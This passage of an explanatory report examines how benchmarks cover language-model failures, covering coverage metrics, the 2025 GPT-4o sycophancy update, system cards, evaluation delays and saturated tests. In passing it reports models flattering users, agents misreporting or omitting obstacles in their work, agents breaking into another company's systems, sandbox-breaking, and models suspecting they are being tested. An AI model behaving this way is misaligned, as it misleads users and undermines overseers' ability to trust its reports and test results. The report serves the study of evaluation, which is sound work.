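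The results were stable when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. Features from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, pointed to similar themes. These checks don't show that the labels are correct. One of the ten best-covered features had a label about English Premier League football, which is a strange result for these benchmarks, so some labels may describe their features badly.

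The method also measures coverage from the questions, not the answers. A question that leaves out a necessary detail can test whether a model asks for it, even if the question wouldn't activate a feature for explaining what is missing. A missing feature is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour is untested. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't detect a gap for a concept the model doesn't represent.

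### How the list changes the percentage

Suppose a list contains six failure modes, and three of them (repetition, position bias and sycophancy) each have a dedicated benchmark. Failure coverage is then 50%. The sycophancy benchmark reports only a combined total for five behaviours: dropping correct answers, accepting false premises, mirroring opinions, praising poor work and endorsing bad decisions.

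Someone now decides that these are five separate failures and replaces "sycophancy" with all five, which brings the list to ten entries. The mixed benchmark no longer counts for any of the five, because a dedicated benchmark has to measure one named failure. Only repetition and position bias are still covered, so failure coverage drops to 20% even though the benchmarks haven't changed.

The result would be different if the sycophancy benchmark had another design.

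| What the sycophancy benchmark reports | Coverage with six entries | Coverage with ten entries |
|---|---|---|
| One total for five mixed behaviours | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| A score for one of the five behaviours | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| A separate score for each behaviour | 3 of 6 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

There is often no obviously correct way to divide a list of failure modes. Ye and colleagues surveyed experts, who disagreed about which behaviours are sycophancy. The graded table of 19 failure modes counts sycophancy as one failure, and that choice affects the total. Automated methods involve similar choices. ErrorMap has a default limit of 25 categories, and Saban obtained between 8 and 25 groups from the same questions, depending on how much weight was given to the questions' wording.

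Coverage is also harder to interpret when search methods keep finding new failures. If a search adds ten real but untested failures to a list, coverage falls even though researchers know more than before.

### What a coverage percentage can support

A coverage percentage is most useful for measuring change. If Iyer and colleagues applied the same grid and rules next year and found nine covered cells instead of six, that would be good evidence that benchmarks had become broader. Percentages from different lists can't be compared this way. For example, the 61.6% from *Bench-2-CoP* is an average share of questions, while the 25% from the security audit is a share of cells.

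A specific gap is often more informative than the total. For example, six named benchmarks have no questions about evading human oversight, and that finding holds however finely the rest of the list is divided. To claim that no benchmark tests this ability, researchers would also have to search specialised ones.

None of these percentages estimates what share of the failures users experience belong to a type with a benchmark. Researchers could estimate that share by checking a random sample of 200 failures from real use. If 150 belonged to a failure mode with a dedicated benchmark, the estimate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Common failure modes would count for more than rare ones, and splitting a failure mode into narrower ones would change the estimate only if its benchmark did not cover all of them. Rare but dangerous failures would need a separate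 assessment, because a sample of 200 would probably contain none.

Zhang and colleagues showed with their ordering agent that such a review is feasible on a small scale. Even for the 150 failures in the example, there might be a benchmark that nobody has run on the model that failed.

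## How soon new models are tested for known failures

Developers can test a model before its release, but most outsiders can't. Early testing is of little use for failures that the developer's tests don't cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o after running several kinds of tests, none of which measured sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the case. OpenAI began rolling out the update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

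The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal (a source of scores for the model's responses in training) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

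Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results of its automated tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. In an A/B test, the small number of people who used the new version seemed to like it.

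Some of the experts who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company chose to rely on the good quantitative results over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

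The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the sycophancy. People often like to hear that they are right, so a test that measures approval can score a sycophantic model above an honest one. The thumbs-up data used in training had the same weakness, so part of the training and part of the testing both favoured sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

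OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. Among other changes, it promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

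A benchmark might still have missed the fault, depending on which form of sycophancy it tested. SycEval tests whether a model holds firm when a user disputes its answers to questions on maths and medicine. A model could do so and still encourage an angry user to do something rash. ELEPHANT's requests for personal advice are closer to what went wrong, but Cheng and colleagues published that benchmark later.

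### What system cards report

System cards show which tests a developer has chosen to publish. The table compares OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It includes two failures, over-refusal and misleading reports of work, that developers have begun to cover. "No heading" means the headings of the card's first nine sections don't mention the failure, and "not checked" means the card may or may not report it.

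| System card | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Repetition, position bias, contradiction | Over-refusal | Misleading reports of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Own section | No heading | No heading | Reported | Own section |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Reported | Not checked |
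| Newest cards from Google and Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

OpenAI's system cards regularly cover hallucination. It has a section in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an update on 7 October, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The October card also shows a change in practice, because it covers an update. In 2025, OpenAI described its safety tests in system cards for big launches, and it later admitted that the release notes for the GPT-4o update contained too little information.

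The missing headings are weaker evidence because a card can discuss sycophancy under another heading, such as mental health. OpenAI can also run a sycophancy test without publishing the result, so the table doesn't show that it broke its 2025 promise. But users can't compare models on a test whose results are private.

Even a published result can be hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2%. The only subsection on hallucinations in the Astra card covers cases that users flagged. If the rates come from those cases, they describe conversations in which something seemed wrong, not everyday use. The rates also can't be compared with Astra's index of 44 on AA-Omniscience, which uses different questions and a different scoring rule.

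OpenAI warns against comparing scores in the Astra card with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns some older models on the current tests to allow a fair comparison. It also corrects its cards. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, it revised Astra's results on the health test HealthBench because the original runs had been misconfigured. A card may also leave out some versions of a model. For example, the GPT-5.4 Thinking card left out GPT-5.4 Pro.

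### When a test stops a release

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it told users about its work. The second complaint resembles the failure OverclaimBench measures, in which an agent gives a misleading report of its work.

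OpenAI had no release test for the fault in GPT-4o in 2025 and overruled the people who sensed it, but in 2026 it had tests for the fault and acted on them. It may also have had stronger reasons to be careful in 2026, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July. The case therefore shows that behavioural tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show that the promises of 2025 led OpenAI to stop this one.

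GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. According to its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released them despite this result. The quoted comparison is only with GPT-6 Astra, so the new models may still have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra at reporting obstacles.

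A test therefore protects users only if the developer also decides what result is unacceptable. If the developer published that limit in advance, outsiders could check whether the company had kept to it. OpenAI did publish the result here, so users at least know to ask an agent what it couldn't finish.

### Do developers keep reporting the same tests?

A few recent cards aren't enough to show whether reporting is improving. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing their models, the latest from the third quarter of 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the 248, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 were mixed.

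The study covers seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental harm and sensitive content such as hate speech. It does not cover loops, position bias or sycophancy. It is indirectly useful for those failures, because it can show whether developers who report a test keep reporting it.

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each kind of impact. A report scored 0 if it did not mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. The yearly figures in the table are averages of their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

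| Year | Models | All seven categories | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025 (first three quarters) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Reporting became less detailed as the number of models grew. Reuel and colleagues found declines even between successive models from the same developer, so new developers who never reported much could explain only part of the fall. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The fall was not steady. The average for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, although the third quarter had only 11 models.

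Interviews with ten representatives of model developers suggest why reporting declines. One said that companies often run evaluations only if these help a product get adopted, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies leave environmental impact out of their reports because they do not want to look bad. Reporting on sensitive content declined less, and interviewees linked the attention this content gets to companies' fear for their reputations. Commercial importance and public attention likewise seem to affect which failure modes get tested.

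Reuel and colleagues also report that third parties gave far more detail than developers, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers searched for third-party work on each kind of impact. A third-party source that ignored privacy would not normally count toward the privacy average, while a developer's report that ignored it scored 0. The developers' average is also uncertain, since the quarterly figures for all 186 release reports give an average of 0.56. The scores measure detail, so a well-documented but invalid test can still score highly.

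### How much outsiders have tested

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results from developers and third parties. Their collection has 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, the number of cells would be

5,816 × 635 = 3,693,160

Of these cells, 49,865 have a score, which is about 1.35%. The average model has scores on fewer than nine of the 635 benchmarks.

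Of the scored pairs, 98.2% have a result from only one party, so hardly any scores have been independently checked. The researchers could compare results from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't depend on how many questions a benchmark has. Others probably come from different settings.

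Testers rarely report the settings they used. The maximum answer length is missing from 95.6% of the results and the temperature from 93.9%. These settings matter for failures such as loops, whose rate can change several-fold with the temperature. On 180 pairs that both third parties and developers had reported, third parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers supplied none.

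Independent testing is more common for safety benchmarks than for others. Developers were the only source of results for 0.8% of the scored pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. Failures such as falsely claiming to have finished work occur mainly in agents, and agent benchmarks are where outsiders are least likely to have checked a developer's figures.

### Empty cells that are not gaps

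The 1.35% figure understates model coverage, because many of the empty cells would be pointless to fill. A text-only model cannot take a test with images. A model that has only been pretrained does not hold conversations, so testing whether it gives in to an objection makes little sense. A tiny model's score on a very hard test would mostly reflect its size.

Many of the 5,816 models are also old, rarely used or close relatives of one another. If a developer releases a model in six sizes, a buyer who wants the largest doesn't need scores for the other five. Benchmarks overlap too, so a model with a recent score on one good over-refusal test may not need scores on four more, although a second test would help show whether the first was valid.

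A cell can also be empty because nobody has added an existing score to the collection. For example, a score published only in a paper's appendix might be missing. *Evaluation Cards* draws on results from 30 organisations and acknowledges that it over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

Model coverage is better measured against the number of scores needed for a particular decision. Suppose a company is choosing among 20 models and cares about the 15 failure modes in the graded table that have a dedicated benchmark. Using one benchmark per failure mode, it needs 300 scores. If it finds 60, model coverage for its purpose is 20%, and the 240 missing scores are real gaps. The other 3.7 million cells in the large table do not affect its choice.

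Conversely, a cell can contain a score even if the current model hasn't been tested in the way it will be used. The score may come from an earlier version with the same name, or from a run without the reasoning mode that the company plans to use. *Evaluation Cards* treats "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as possible names for one model. Merging such names makes results easier to find, but it can also attach an old score to a new model if one of the names refers to an updated version.

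### Measuring the delay

Evaluation lag is the time from a model's release to its first published score on a benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and Mazur's benchmark of story pairs included a position bias score for it by 21 April, at most 47 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so the score may have applied to OpenAI's newest model for only two days.

This delay includes the time Mazur needed to finish the benchmark, which he released that same month. Running an existing test on another model should be quicker. Academic publication is much slower. The 2024 preprint of *Judging the Judges* covered nine judges, and the version published in December 2025 covered 15, which made its conclusions more general. But all 15 dated from 2024 or earlier, so even the newest was about a year old by then.

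How much a delay matters depends on when new models are released. The next table uses the dates of OpenAI's system cards and its list of releases for autumn 2026 to show when each model's score would have appeared if testers had needed 47 days per model.

| Model | Released | Next version in the same line | Score after 47 days | Time left as the newest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 17 November | 20 October | 28 days |
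| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 29 September | 8 November | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 17 November | 15 November | 2 days |

Scores for GPT-6 Sol would have arrived 40 days after its successor was released. OpenAI also updated GPT-6 Sol on 7 October without giving it a new number. An outsider who began testing in September and finished in November might have combined results from two models under one name. Testers can reduce this risk by recording the exact version and date of every run.

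A late score can still be useful because older models can stay in use after a new version is released. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a case from November. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer it, and blocked requests about biology go to Claude Opus 5. Someone who thinks they are using the newest model may therefore get an answer from an older one, and the older model's scores are the relevant ones for that answer.

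OpenAI began to withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update three days after finishing the rollout, so even an outsider who took only a week to test it would have published a score for a version that most people could no longer use. Catching failures that appear suddenly in an update requires testing before release or close monitoring straight afterwards.

### Why an average lag can mislead

The average lag between a model's release and its first test leaves out models that nobody has tested. Suppose a developer released ten models, all at least 200 days ago. Outsiders tested three of them for sycophancy, 20, 40 and 60 days after release, and have never tested the other seven. The median lag for the three tested models is 40 days, but a user who picked one of the ten at random would have only a 30% chance of finding a sycophancy score, even 200 days after its release.

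Doctors face the same problem when they study survival, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. The usual solution is to count deaths by a fixed time. For benchmarks, the equivalent is the share of models with a score 30, 60 and 90 days after release. In the example, the shares are 10%, 30% and 30%. These figures reflect both how quickly models are tested and how many are tested, and they don't improve when testers skip difficult models.

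Reuel and colleagues found that third parties tested American models most and Chinese models next, and they attribute this mainly to popularity. Testing popular models first is a sensible use of limited time if the aim is to protect the most users. However, a small developer's model, or one built for a less widely spoken language, may never get a score.

### What happens when a test becomes too easy

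A benchmark can also stop being useful as models improve. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. Another test measures whether users can override higher-priority instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks in that test, so a better model could show almost no improvement on it.

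OpenAI has also replaced its standard tests of responses to harmful requests with harder ones, built around real conversations in which its existing models did not respond ideally. The harder tests show differences between models again, but they exaggerate a new model's improvement over the old ones. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 10% of all prompts, independently. If the developer builds a test only from prompts that the old model failed, the old model will fail all of them and the new one only 10%, although the two are equally good. OpenAI notes a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected older models to do badly because it had designed the attacks against them.

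An independent set of prompts would avoid this bias, as would choosing the difficult prompts with a model outside the comparison.

A saturated test can still detect a fault that returns. The GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic than its predecessor, so a simple sycophancy test that earlier versions passed easily might have detected the problem. Such a test can be small. Suppose a model normally fails 1% of the items and an update raises this to 10%. A developer that investigates whenever it sees five or more failures among 100 items will catch the faulty update about 98% of the time, and will investigate an unchanged model in only about 0.3% of runs.

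OpenAI already reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models to check that they no longer work. The same approach would suit loops, position bias and sycophancy. Developers could keep a small private sample of old test items and run it on every update. Outsiders could repeat the tests more easily if the sample were public, but developers could then train on it.

### Ways to shorten the delay

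Maintained rankings, such as AA-Omniscience, are the most direct way to get new models tested promptly. But they depend on continued funding and interest, and popular ones give developers a reason to tune their models to the test.

The cost of computing is modest for one test and large for all of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens of output for Fable 5.2. Pipis and colleagues collected 7,200 responses from each model to study loops, with a limit of 30,000 tokens each. If every response reached the limit, the output would cost

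7,200 × 30,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $8,640

Testing a new model with one response to each of the 60 problems at a single temperature would cost at most $72. A tester could run this test first and pay for the full study only if the result looked bad. By contrast, filling the 3.6 million empty cells in the *Evaluation Cards* collection at $100 each would cost about $364 million, mostly for scores that nobody needs.

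Fiedler advises having people check an LLM judge separately for each model, which may take longer than the computing. At two minutes per answer, labeling 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours. Benchmarks that a program can score don't need this step, so they are the easiest to keep up to date.

Automated tools such as Bloom and Petri can speed up test writing. They help most when a new failure has no benchmark, because tracking a known failure across models requires fixed scenarios.

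A shared format for results would make existing scores easier to find and compare. *Evaluation Cards* uses one called Every Eval Ever, which has fields for the test settings and for whether the developer ran the test. Its tool collects what testers have already published and flags what is missing, rather than asking them to fill in long new forms, because earlier attempts of that kind had little success. The tool cannot supply a missing detail, such as the temperature setting, and it does not run benchmarks. It would reduce the delay mainly by saving testers from repeating each other's work.

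### Access before release

Early access can reduce the delay to zero. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI's models from within the company. The plan has rules on conflicts of interest, publishing findings and settling disputes.

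These rules matter because an assessor who relies on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. A right to publish negative results makes the arrangement more credible. Outside assessors are also unlikely to spend scarce time on ordinary failures, such as a model picking whichever of two stories it is shown first, because OpenAI's pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and many of the tests that outsiders run before release concern severe dangers. Developers could cover these failures with little effort by running public benchmarks themselves and letting an outsider repeat a sample.

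Longer testing before release also helps. Anthropic's head of research product management, Dianne Penn, told reporters that the company had tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for longer and with new types of evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The models were released about ten weeks after the previous versions. A company that delays a release loses sales, especially if its competitors do not wait.

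More time for testing doesn't guarantee a realistic result. Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced a suspicion that they were in a test. Their test results are therefore a less certain guide to their behaviour in real use, according to Anthropic, which also relies on other evidence, such as monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts. A low failure rate on the day of release is most convincing if a sample of real conversations from the following weeks shows a similar rate.

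### Models that disappear

When a developer withdraws a commercial model, outsiders can no longer test it, so any gaps in its benchmark results remain. This limits research on how failures develop, because a benchmark published in 2026 cannot be run on a closed model withdrawn in 2025. For example, researchers would need OpenAI to give them access to the withdrawn, sycophantic version of GPT-4o to compare it with today's models on ELEPHANT or SPINE.

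Open models don't have this problem, because anyone who has kept a copy can run it again. For closed models, testers can save the complete outputs and the settings. Later researchers can then use a better scoring method to check those outputs for loops, contradictions or flattery. Saved outputs are less useful for measuring position bias and sycophancy under pressure, which require new responses.
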